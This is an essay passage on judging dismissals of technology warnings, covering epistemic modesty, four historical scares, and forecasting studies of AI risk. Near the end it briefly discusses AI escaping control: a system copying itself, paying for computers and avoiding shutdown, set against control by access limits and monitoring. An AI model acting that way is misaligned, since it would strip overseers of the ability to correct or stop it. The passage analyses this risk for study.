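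A person can also be right for reasons they can't explain. Beckstead retells a story about villagers in Java who treated children with night blindness by dripping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. Visiting researchers couldn't see how this would help until they noticed that the villagers then fed the rest of the liver to the child. Liver is rich in vitamin A, which the children lacked, but the villagers didn't consider the meal part of the treatment. Likewise, a critic who gives a poor reason for dismissing a warning might still be right to dismiss it. But the villagers had treated many children and could see who recovered, and nobody has had that kind of practice with an unprecedented technology.

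Beckstead says his method is weaker where people won't consider arguments carefully, as often happens with religion and politics. He also thinks it is weak where someone betting against accepted opinion would risk little, might gain a lot and would soon find out whether they were right. Many warnings about technology don't meet this last condition, because by the time we know whether they were right, it may be too late to act.

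Gregory Lewis goes further in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He argues that in most cases people should put the consensus of experts above their own convictions, because relying on one's own judgement leads to bias and overconfidence. He gives the example of day traders, who are betting against people who know far more when they buy and sell shares on a hunch.

Modesty can lead to double counting. Suppose Anna thinks a warning is 80 per cent likely to be true and Ben, who is equally competent, thinks it is 20 per cent likely. Ben hears Anna's figure and moves to 50 per cent. If Anna then hears "50 per cent" and takes it for Ben's own judgement, she will move to 65 per cent, although both should have ended up at 50. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends keeping two figures: a "credence by my lights", based on your own view of the evidence, and a "credence all things considered",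 which allows for what others think. The first is usually more useful to report, because other people can combine it with their own.

A jury needs its members to judge for themselves. If 101 jurors each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and vote independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but if 100 of them copy the first, that falls to 60 per cent. Many philosophers think a rational person must regard their own standards of reasoning as among the best available to them. Daoust argues in *Should Agents Be Immodest?* that people with limited abilities who work together, as jurors do, may reasonably think otherwise.

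Yudkowsky attacked modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He thinks people should ask whether the experts in a field have good incentives to get a particular answer right. It is hard to beat the stock market, because anyone who spots a mispriced share can make money by correcting the price. But central bank officials don't lose their own money when they set a bad policy. Yudkowsky had sided with economists who said the Bank of Japan was keeping money too tight, and when the economy improved after the bank changed course in 2013, he took this as a sign they had been right. His other main example is his partner's winter depression. Ordinary light boxes had not cured it, so he hung more than a hundred bright bulbs in their home, which he says worked.

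He also argues that hardly anyone applies modesty consistently. Many of its defenders are atheists, for example, though most people believe in a god. And he thinks that worrying about whether one is entitled to an opinion takes time away from studying the question itself.

Defenders of modesty reply that Yudkowsky's two successes are weak evidence. In the first, he adopted the view of recognised economists, and the second involved a single patient. The defenders agree that experts sometimes fail, but doubt that he or anyone else can reliably tell when. A person who overrules experts in ten fields needs to report every case, not only the successes.

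Lewis and Yudkowsky would each have some reason to discount an unexamined dismissal. Lewis wants people to follow the consensus of those who know the subject, and a machine learning expert who has never heard of instrumental convergence doesn't know that part of the subject. Yudkowsky would ask what such experts gain by looking into the argument, and most of them probably gain very little, since their careers depend on other work. A modest reader could still follow these experts on how AI systems work and look elsewhere for a judgement of the argument.

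### What to ask of a dismissal

Goldman's paper lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts. All five apply both to people who dismiss warnings and to people who give them.

| Kind of evidence | What a novice can check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether each side answers the other's points | A skilled debater may look better than a truthful one |
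| Agreement from other experts | How many agree, and whether they judged independently | Followers may be repeating one person's opinion |
| Judgements of the experts' competence | Degrees, prizes and colleagues' opinions | The competence may be in a neighbouring subject |
| Interests and biases | Who pays them, and what they would lose by being wrong | Both sides may have something to gain |
| Track record | Whether their earlier predictions came true | Easy predictions make anyone look accurate |

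Goldman thinks track records are especially useful because a novice can check some predictions without understanding how the experts made them. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer named. There are few such tests for warnings about unprecedented technologies, but some experts on both sides have made checkable predictions about the next year or two, such as what AI systems would be able to do.

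A novice who can talk to a critic, or read what the critic wrote, can learn more by asking three questions.

How much a dismissal tells us depends on what the critic has read. If they have read nothing and rely on the record of past warnings, their dismissal is evidence only about the prior. If they have read a newspaper summary, they may have rejected an argument that nobody made. If they rely on a colleague who studied the argument, we should ask the colleague. A dismissal is much better evidence when the critic read the whole case and was not persuaded, particularly if they didn't volunteer to read it.

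A critic of Chan and colleagues might say that r is below 1, or that experiments will run short of computing power. Other people can check either claim, but they can't check "It sounds like science fiction" unless the critic says which part is impossible. The warning also may not depend on the premise the critic denies.

One way to test a dismissal is to ask the critic what would change their mind. A critic who thinks a lack of computing power will stall AI self-improvement might name a rate of progress that would prove them wrong. A critic who says nothing could change their mind would have dismissed the warning whether or not it was true, so their dismissal is no evidence against it. People who believe the warning should have to answer the same question. Andreessen asks them what observation could show that it is false, and they can fairly ask him what a machine would have to do before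 he accepted that it had goals.

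## Four past warnings judged by what was known at the time

Physicists learned to release atomic energy, and the gases in spray cans did damage the ozone layer. Genetic engineering has not caused an epidemic, and nobody has built the self-copying machines that the "grey goo" warning described. People can only be judged on the evidence they had, even though hindsight makes it easy to mock whoever was wrong.

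### The nuclear chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" was talking moonshine. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace the three decades of speculation that had annoyed him. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator, and newspapers claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. By 1933 nobody had found such a detonator or a way to power a car with radium.

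An outsider could have turned that record into a prior. After 30 years without success, the rule of succession gives a 12 in 43 chance, or about 28 per cent, of success within the next 12 years. Someone who initially expected about one such breakthrough per century, and gave that estimate as much weight as 100 years of observation, would have put the chance at 8 or 9 per cent. Both figures are too high to justify calling the idea moonshine.

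Rutherford had a better reason for scepticism than the track record of past technology fears. In 1932 two physicists at his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. If every proton carried a million electronvolts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as it released. Rutherford had examined this method, and his scepticism about it was correct.

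He had not ruled out a reaction that produces its own projectiles. According to Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of such a reaction while crossing a London street. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and so on. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron that does the same, and dies out if it leads to fewer. This condition resembles the one on r in Chan and colleagues' feedback loop.

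When Szilard visited Rutherford, however, he proposed a different scheme, in which alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements and the protons would then split lithium. The known hit rates were far too low for this to work, and Szilard said he was thrown out of the office. He patented the neutron version in 1934 but wrongly thought beryllium would work. Later he tried indium, which also failed, and on 21 December 1938 he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. It was reasonable for a physicist to doubt him in 1937, because he had a sound mechanism but had found no material that would sustain it. Rutherford had become less dismissive by 1936, when he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them using little energy.

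Rutherford also made a worse argument, telling a friend that if atoms could disintegrate in this way, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". Otto Frisch, who helped to explain nuclear fission, similarly concluded in 1939 that uranium deposits would not exist if a chain reaction were possible. The cosmic-ray argument for the Large Hadron Collider's safety has the same form, but cosmic rays do cause comparable collisions, whereas ore in the ground is a poor guide to what people can do with purified uranium. In 1972 French scientists discovered that chain reactions had in fact occurred about two billion years earlier in uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon, which had worked as natural reactors.

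In the same month that Szilard gave up, two chemists in Berlin found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Frisch and his aunt, the physicist Lise Meitner, worked out that the nucleus had split in two and released about 200 million electronvolts. When the news reached Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer claimed to have proved that this was impossible. A few hours later he saw the signals from splitting nuclei on a colleague's screen, and within minutes he suggested that the splitting should also release neutrons.

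Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists to keep the subject secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, replied "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard describes going with the physicist I. I. Rabi to ask why. Fermi said a chain reaction was a "remote possibility" and, when Rabi pressed him, put it at 10 per cent. Rabi, who had publicly agreed with Rutherford in 1933, answered that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

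Fermi had thought about the question, and his estimate of 10 per cent was defensible, though perhaps low. Szilard expected fission to release neutrons because the fragments of a split uranium nucleus start with more neutrons than nuclei of their size normally hold. The two men disagreed more about what to do than about the odds. Both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

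A cheap experiment showed that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and put it inside a block of beryllium. The beryllium then gave off slow neutrons, so any fast ones would have to come from splitting uranium. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn detected fast neutrons after one afternoon's work. Fermi's group and a French team also detected neutrons from uranium by other methods, and early estimates ranged from about 2 to 3.5 neutrons per split. Fermi then agreed to hold back his results, and did so until the French published theirs.

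Niels Bohr reasoned that a bomb would require uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and that separating enough "would take the entire efforts of a country". In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms would be enough, when others had assumed tons. Rhodes recounts that Bohr later told the physicist Edward Teller that the Americans had turned their whole country into a factory, as he had said they would have to. Bohr was roughly right about the effort required, but he had assumed that no country would make that effort.

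Being right early did not give Szilard much influence. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of him, his patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. His campaign for secrecy probably slowed the German bomb project, but this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

### The ozone layer

The American chemist Thomas Midgley helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants. By 1974 people had used them for four decades without visible harm, so an outsider might have given a new warning about them a low prior. But an outsider who started from the health controversies Mazur studied, more than half of which involved valid warnings, would have given it a prior above 50%. Because the two starting points gave such different priors, much depended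 on the specific argument against CFCs.

Two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, supplied one that year. Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, argued that because CFCs hardly react with anything, they would survive for 40 to 150 years and drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine atoms (Cl), which would attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

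Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer would let through more ultraviolet light and cause more skin cancer.

CFC makers answered that nobody had proved that the gases reached the stratosphere, that they split apart there, or that the chlorine then destroyed ozone. These objections were fair in 1974, and scientists could test each one by measurement. By the end of 1976 researchers had evidence against all three.

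Other reactions had no such content. *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole* recounts that *Chemical Week* quoted the chairman of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, calling the theory "a science fiction tale". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning*, the president of an aerosol company suggested in 1977 that the KGB was orchestrating the criticism of CFCs. People with a $28 billion industry to protect might have said these things whether or not the theory was true, so their remarks were almost no evidence against it.

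DuPont's public position was more careful. In a 1975 advertisement quoted in EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, it asked for more facts before "a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence". It also promised to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard, according to the campaigners' case study *DU PONT*. This partly explained what would change its mind, but DuPont did not say what evidence would count. In 1979 the company correctly said that nobody had detected any ozone depletion. This proved little, because the loss that the theory predicted by then was too small to distinguish from natural variation.

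The better critics prompted changes to the estimates. James Lovelock, who had first measured CFCs in the air, called for "a bit of British caution", according to the New Statesman (2012). In 1976 defenders of CFCs suggested that nitrogen compounds might bind the chlorine. Rowland took this seriously and announced, before he had checked the result thoroughly, that his estimates of ozone loss had been 20 to 30 per cent too high. The corrected estimates still included most of the damage he had predicted.

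Industry money may also have strengthened the case, because a theory that survives research paid for by its opponents has been tested harder than one checked only by its supporters. Skepticblog's *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012) reports that trade associations gave scientists more than $5 million in grants, perhaps hoping for results that would contradict Molina and Rowland.

In 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey published measurements showing that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 units to below 200 since the early 1970s. Nobody had predicted this. Molina and Rowland's 1974 theory was right about chlorine, but it implied a slow loss around the world, mostly at high altitude. Icy clouds over Antarctica let chlorine destroy ozone far faster, through reactions the models had left out.

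Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, while research aircraft were still collecting the best evidence that chlorine had caused the ozone hole. DuPont announced the following year that it would stop making the gases. Some people still dismissed the theory. *The ozone backlash* mentions the radio host Rush Limbaugh, who called the theory a hoax, and a magazine article that claimed to expose ozone research as a politically motivated scam.

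### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. The biologist Robert Pollack objected that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes, and Berg put the experiment on hold. A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine the DNA of any two organisms.

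In July 1974 a letter from a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments "until the potential hazards of such recombinant DNA molecules have been better evaluated". Baltimore (2022), who helped to organise the letter, calls the request revolutionary in *Session I Keynote*. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and ended the pause. They recommended stricter precautions for riskier experiments and advised against a few altogether.

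Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, notes that nature produces many harmless organisms and very few extremely dangerous ones, and that laboratory mutants had usually been feeble. But she adds that a new way of making organisms might not follow the same pattern, especially when people start with cancer viruses and gut bacteria. Laboratories also had accidents. In 1973 smallpox escaped from one in London and killed two people. Given this record, an outsider should have thought it unlikely that any one experiment would cause an epidemic, and more likely that somebody in a laboratory would fall ill.

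The critics knew the subject as well as the people raising the alarm did. James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind. At Asilomar he voted against the organisers' statement, as did Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg. Bernard Davis argued that an altered organism would compete badly outside the laboratory. His argument was about the mechanism, and it has held up well.

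Both camps had weaknesses in judging the risk. Scientists tended to think other people's experiments were dangerous and their own safe, and Pollack admitted he would probably have explained away his worries if they had affected his own work. Critics also complained that the organisers had left out health and environmental experts, who had less to lose from stricter rules.

In the late 1970s researchers at the US National Institutes of Health gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. Biologists also learned that DNA often moves between different organisms in nature, which made the new combinations seem less unusual. No single measurement was decisive, but regulators relaxed the rules as such evidence came in. By 2015 the rules placed few constraints on research.

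Grace concludes that the feared dangers were close to non-existent, but that experts still disagree about whether the scientists of 1975 should have known this. Many who called for caution never thought disaster was likely, so the safe outcome is only weak evidence that they were wrong to do so.

So the precautions have to be judged by their drawbacks and what they could have achieved. The pause lasted about seven months and covered three types of experiment. It delayed promising work but improved habits in laboratories where newcomers to the field had been handling microbes carelessly. The political drawbacks were greater. According to Distillations, legislators wanted to control the research, and by 1977 the controversy left Berg hardly any time for his own research. Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response".

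The safety rules might not have prevented the worst outcomes. Grace imagines organisms escaping about once a month and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. These precautions would prevent half the cases if the organism caused stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay that by only about a month. The pause is easier to defend than the rules because it gave people time to examine the danger before they created it. It required little sacrifice and little evidence was available, so it was a sensible precaution, even though the danger turned out not to exist.

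### Self-replicating nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things by putting atoms in chosen places. Some could build copies of themselves. If each copy took 1,000 seconds to build, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, and in less than two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, provided they didn't run out of materials. Drexler was enthusiastic about the technology, but he warned that if self-copying machines escaped, they could out-compete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust.

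Bacteria show that molecular machinery can copy itself, and *E. coli* can double in about 20 minutes, close to Drexler's figure. But every colony soon runs short of food or meets competitors, which usually stops such growth. Nobody had built an assembler, so there was no record of accidents. A reasonable outsider would have started with a very low probability of disaster in the next few decades, but could not have calculated it from past cases.

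The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, became the best-known critic. He said Drexler's book had started his own interest in the field. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler's "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to control every atom in a reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms they picked up.

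The two men continued the argument in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that make proteins) build molecules without them. Smalley accepted this but said that enzymes need water, so they could not make things like steel or silicon chips. His claim about water was too strong, because chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry solvents. Drexler answered that his machines would not depend on enzymes but would push reactive molecules together mechanically. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of scaring children and said that there would be no self-replicating nanobots.

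Sceptics were right to doubt that self-copying machines were about to appear. Smalley had examined the idea and found real difficulties, but they did not justify certainty that nobody could ever build one. Neither man could point to an experiment that would soon settle the question.

A design that made the dangerous machines unnecessary weakened the warning most. *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), by Chris Phoenix and Drexler, argued that a factory could use tiny machines that were fixed in place and fed prepared chemicals. The factory could make parts for another factory, but nothing in it could survive outside. A replicator that could survive in the wild would be much harder to design and would have little commercial use. Phoenix and Drexler therefore thought an accidental disaster was unlikely, though they still wanted a ban on deliberately building such replicators and worried more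 about a military arms race.

The original argument depended on free-living replicators being possible, on people building them, and on some escaping and outgrowing the life around them. Smalley argued that they were impossible, and Phoenix and Drexler argued against the main reason for building them. Their argument lowers the probability of an accident even if Smalley was wrong. The feared accident has not happened, but nobody has built the machines, so we have learned little about what they would do.

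### Comparing the four

| Warning | What the record suggested | Informed doubts | What moved opinion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction | About 8 to 28 per cent for usable atomic energy within 12 years of 1933 | Accelerators wasted energy, and no suitable element was known | The discovery of fission and the neutron measurements of 1939 | A reactor in 1942 and bombs in 1945 |
| Ozone loss | Low from 40 years of safe use, above even from other health warnings | Nobody had measured the steps, and nitrogen compounds might tie up chlorine | Atmospheric measurements from 1975, then the Antarctic data of 1985 | Real damage, followed by cuts in CFCs |
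| Recombinant DNA | Low for an epidemic, higher for a laboratory infection | Altered organisms would compete badly | Experiments and experience over several years | No epidemic, and looser rules |
| Nanomachines | Very low, with no comparable cases to count | Atoms would be hard to control | A factory design without free-living replicators | Nobody has built one |

The critics' reputations are a poor guide to whether they were right. Rutherford and Bohr were among the greatest physicists alive, and both underestimated how soon people would use atomic energy. Watson and Lederberg, with comparable reputations in biology, were right that the danger from recombinant DNA was small. What a critic had examined is a better guide. Rutherford could be trusted about accelerators, but his calculation did not cover a neutron chain reaction.

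All four warnings described a mechanism, so that did not distinguish the true warnings from the others. The mechanisms differed in how easily people could test a single step without risking the disaster. Szilard could count neutrons without building a bomb, and chemists could look for CFCs in the stratosphere without waiting for skin cancer. Biologists could test altered bacteria on mice. Drexler's critics had no similar test, so the dispute remained an argument about designs.

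A quick, decisive measurement is excellent when available, but only the chain reaction had one. The Antarctic data came 11 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. Being able to measure something also doesn't show what the result will be. Experiments on indium ended Szilard's hopes for that element, and the experiment on uranium revived his fears. Of the three features, a mechanism with separately testable steps was the most useful, because people could work out from it what to measure and doubters had a fair way to be proved right or wrong.

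Four chosen cases cannot establish a rule. They were selected so that two came true, so they can't show how often warnings come true. They could also make a useless feature look predictive. If a coin toss decided whether a feature was present in each case, the feature would perfectly separate the two true warnings from the other two one time in eight. With three such features, the chance that at least one would do so is about one in three. Szilard is also famous because uranium splits. If it had behaved like indium, he would probably be forgotten, or remembered only for expecting too much of the atom.

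## What happened when sceptics and the worried examined AI risk together

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe and eleven who feared that it would. The two groups spent eight weeks studying each other's reasons, and the institute recorded their estimates of the risk before and after. If sceptics dismiss the danger mainly because they have never examined the argument for it, these sceptics should have become more worried.

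### An earlier attempt

The institute had already run a larger exercise of this kind, a tournament from June to October 2022 in which 169 people forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. The organisers rewarded people for sharing their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

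Some readers thought the test hadn't assessed the arguments fairly. Scott Alexander suspected that many of the forecasters had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and that even a clever person couldn't absorb it in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird wrote that discussion within the teams declined as the tournament went on.

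### Eight weeks of argument

The 2023 project was meant to remove these excuses. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the full results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. For the sceptical group, they chose nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

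The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

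Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The study defined this as either human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the world's yearly output stayed below $1 trillion (in 2022 dollars) or its population stayed below one million. The collapse had to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years without a break.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
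|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their average fell from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent, so it is hard to see any movement towards the worried group. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they had done so because governments and the public were starting to take the risk seriously, which is a reason to worry less but didn't come from the sceptics. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the project began, and AI was in the news throughout.

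The definition explains some of the gap. A disaster that killed 90 per cent of people wouldn't count if the survivors rebuilt. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction might be five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. But when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the median sceptic still said 1 per cent and the median worried participant said 32 per cent.

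### What the lack of movement tells an outsider

To check whether the two groups had talked past each other, the researchers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that it is very hard to kill everybody, and that the case for danger is theoretical. The worried participants gave much the same list when they described the sceptics' case. The sceptics could likewise explain why the other side expected AI to be hard to control, and why competition might make its developers careless.

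Ignorance of the arguments can't be the main reason these eleven people were unconvinced. A person can, however, summarise an argument without appreciating its strength, and some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them. Ignorance may explain why many others are unconvinced, including the experts in Field's survey who had never heard of instrumental convergence.

Most of these sceptics were paid by the hour, so they also stayed in the study, whereas Trammell's doubters drop out. But the researchers had picked them for holding a strong view and defending it well, which probably made them less likely to change their minds than someone who had dismissed a headline. The study also had no comparison group, so we can't say how eight weeks of news alone would have changed the estimates.

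An outsider can treat each sceptic who stays unpersuaded as evidence against the warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 hours would persuade 15 per cent of such sceptics of a true warning and 5 per cent of a false one. A sceptic who stays unpersuaded then has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. Eleven independent ones would have a combined ratio of about 0.3, enough to lower an outsider's estimate from 10 per cent to about 3. The real combined ratio should be much closer to 1, because the eleven shared a forum for two months and nine of them shared a way of forecasting. The worried participants heard the sceptics' best replies and mostly stayed worried, which by the same reasoning is evidence for the warning.

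If the sceptics had changed their minds, that wouldn't have proved the warning true, because false arguments can also persuade people, as Alexander found with ancient history.

Projects of this kind, which psychologists call adversarial collaborations, seldom end with one side conceding. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34 per cent said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they hadn't, and 41 per cent gave complicated answers, such as that each theory had evolved a bit. Those scholars could run a joint experiment, whereas the 22 people in the AI project could examine only arguments and forecasts.

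### Two ideas of what happens by default

The groups disagreed mainly about what advanced AI would lead to, rather than how capable it will become. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88 per cent. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

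The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause at least one of several bad outcomes within a thousand years, against 40 per cent in the worried group. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in how people rate their own lives. So the sceptics did not think AI was safe. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of most people dying.

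Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to assumptions that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, that new technologies take longer to spread than enthusiasts expect, and that people react when something begins to hurt them. The worried group started from what has happened to less capable species, such as the many large mammals that humans drove to extinction without particularly wanting to. On this view, people should expect trouble once there is something much more capable than they are.

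One worried participant, whom the study calls Teshi, described how these assumptions affect the calculation. A sceptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities. To use invented numbers, four steps with a 20 per cent chance each give a 0.16 per cent chance of extinction. A worried person lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are three, each with a 93 per cent chance, the chance that at least one fails is about 20 per cent. Both calculations are correct, and their results are close to the two groups' medians.

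The usual warnings about long chains of steps apply to both lists, but checking the steps won't settle which list to start from. That depends on what a powerful AI system would do if nobody did anything special. The sceptics' list is the right one if the system would leave people alone unless several things went wrong, and the worried group's is right if it would push people aside unless somebody had managed to give it suitable aims.

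The groups also disagreed about how much to trust theoretical reasoning. One sceptic, Blake, was "deeply suspicious" of the idea that carefully worked-out scenarios would bear much relation to reality. Another, Gus, distrusted thought experiments after spending time on them at college. The worried participants replied that past cases are a poor guide to something with no close precedent. When the researchers asked for the sceptics' best arguments, Stella, a worried participant, included the claim that reasoning with many steps and vague terms such as "intelligence" is often wrong.

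Both the sceptics and the worried relied on base rates as well as arguments. The worried side's base rate was the fate of other species, and one worried participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other animals had gone extinct once humans arrived. The sceptics treated slow change as the precedent for AI, but they needed some account of AI to explain why that precedent was the right one.

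### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread through society at a pace that people and institutions set, and that people can keep control of it by familiar methods. A technology that is "normal" in this sense can still change almost everything, as electricity did.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that news about AI often conflates: inventing a better method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. A laboratory may improve a model in months, but a hospital still has to test it, train staff to use it, and take responsibility for its mistakes. Factories needed decades to get much benefit from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor are unimpressed when a model passes a bar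 exam, since lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

They make a similar argument about losing control of AI. They think companies will not hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable at less important ones. They also think people can restrain a system whose aims they don't fully trust by limiting its access, monitoring it and keeping the means to stop it. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

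Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much better than a list of old panics because they name the processes they expect AI to share with earlier technologies, which gives critics specific claims to dispute.

The most direct reply is that AI research may not have to wait for other industries to adopt AI. In the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe, a company uses the AI system it has built to build the next one. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the economic effects but wouldn't slow the loop much, although experiments, computing power and training time still could. So Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that hospitals and factories will adopt AI slowly, but wrong to expect the same of AI laboratories.

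Worried participants in the 2023 project also replied that companies in a race would not be so careful. Teshi called the leading laboratories reckless and said they had neglected many straightforward precautions. If that is true, a system could get important powers before anyone had shown it to be reliable. The history of leaded petrol shows that companies don't always wait for proof of safety, although petrol, unlike an AI system, doesn't make decisions.

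Finally, a system that acts on its own aims might take powers that nobody gave it. Software that can copy itself to other computers, pay for them and avoid being switched off doesn't need anyone to adopt it. Limits on access are meant to prevent this, and people can test before a disaster happens whether those limits would hold against a very capable system. This was the most useful question the 2023 project found.

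### How the forecasters have done so far

Some evidence about the two ways of reasoning has since come in. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gave results for the first 38 of the 172 questions from 2022. These included questions on four AI benchmarks. Three concerned language models' scores on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long passages (QuALITY). The fourth concerned when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

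| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Dividing the experts' figure by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4 on each question. The four results aren't independent, because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If they were, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1. Counting the results as little more than one surprise reduces that to perhaps 3 or 4 to 1.

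Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts (on questions in their own fields) were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Expecting fast change made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

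Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This is a success for reasoning from the record, but the institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule of no change is bound to do well on those. It can't have done well on the mathematics tests, where scores rose sharply.

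The two rules also lead to different conclusions about AI. A person who expects the future to resemble the present will be calm, while a person who extends the trend in test scores may be alarmed, though both are using the record. The results therefore support starting from simple patterns but don't show which pattern a sceptic about AI risk should choose.

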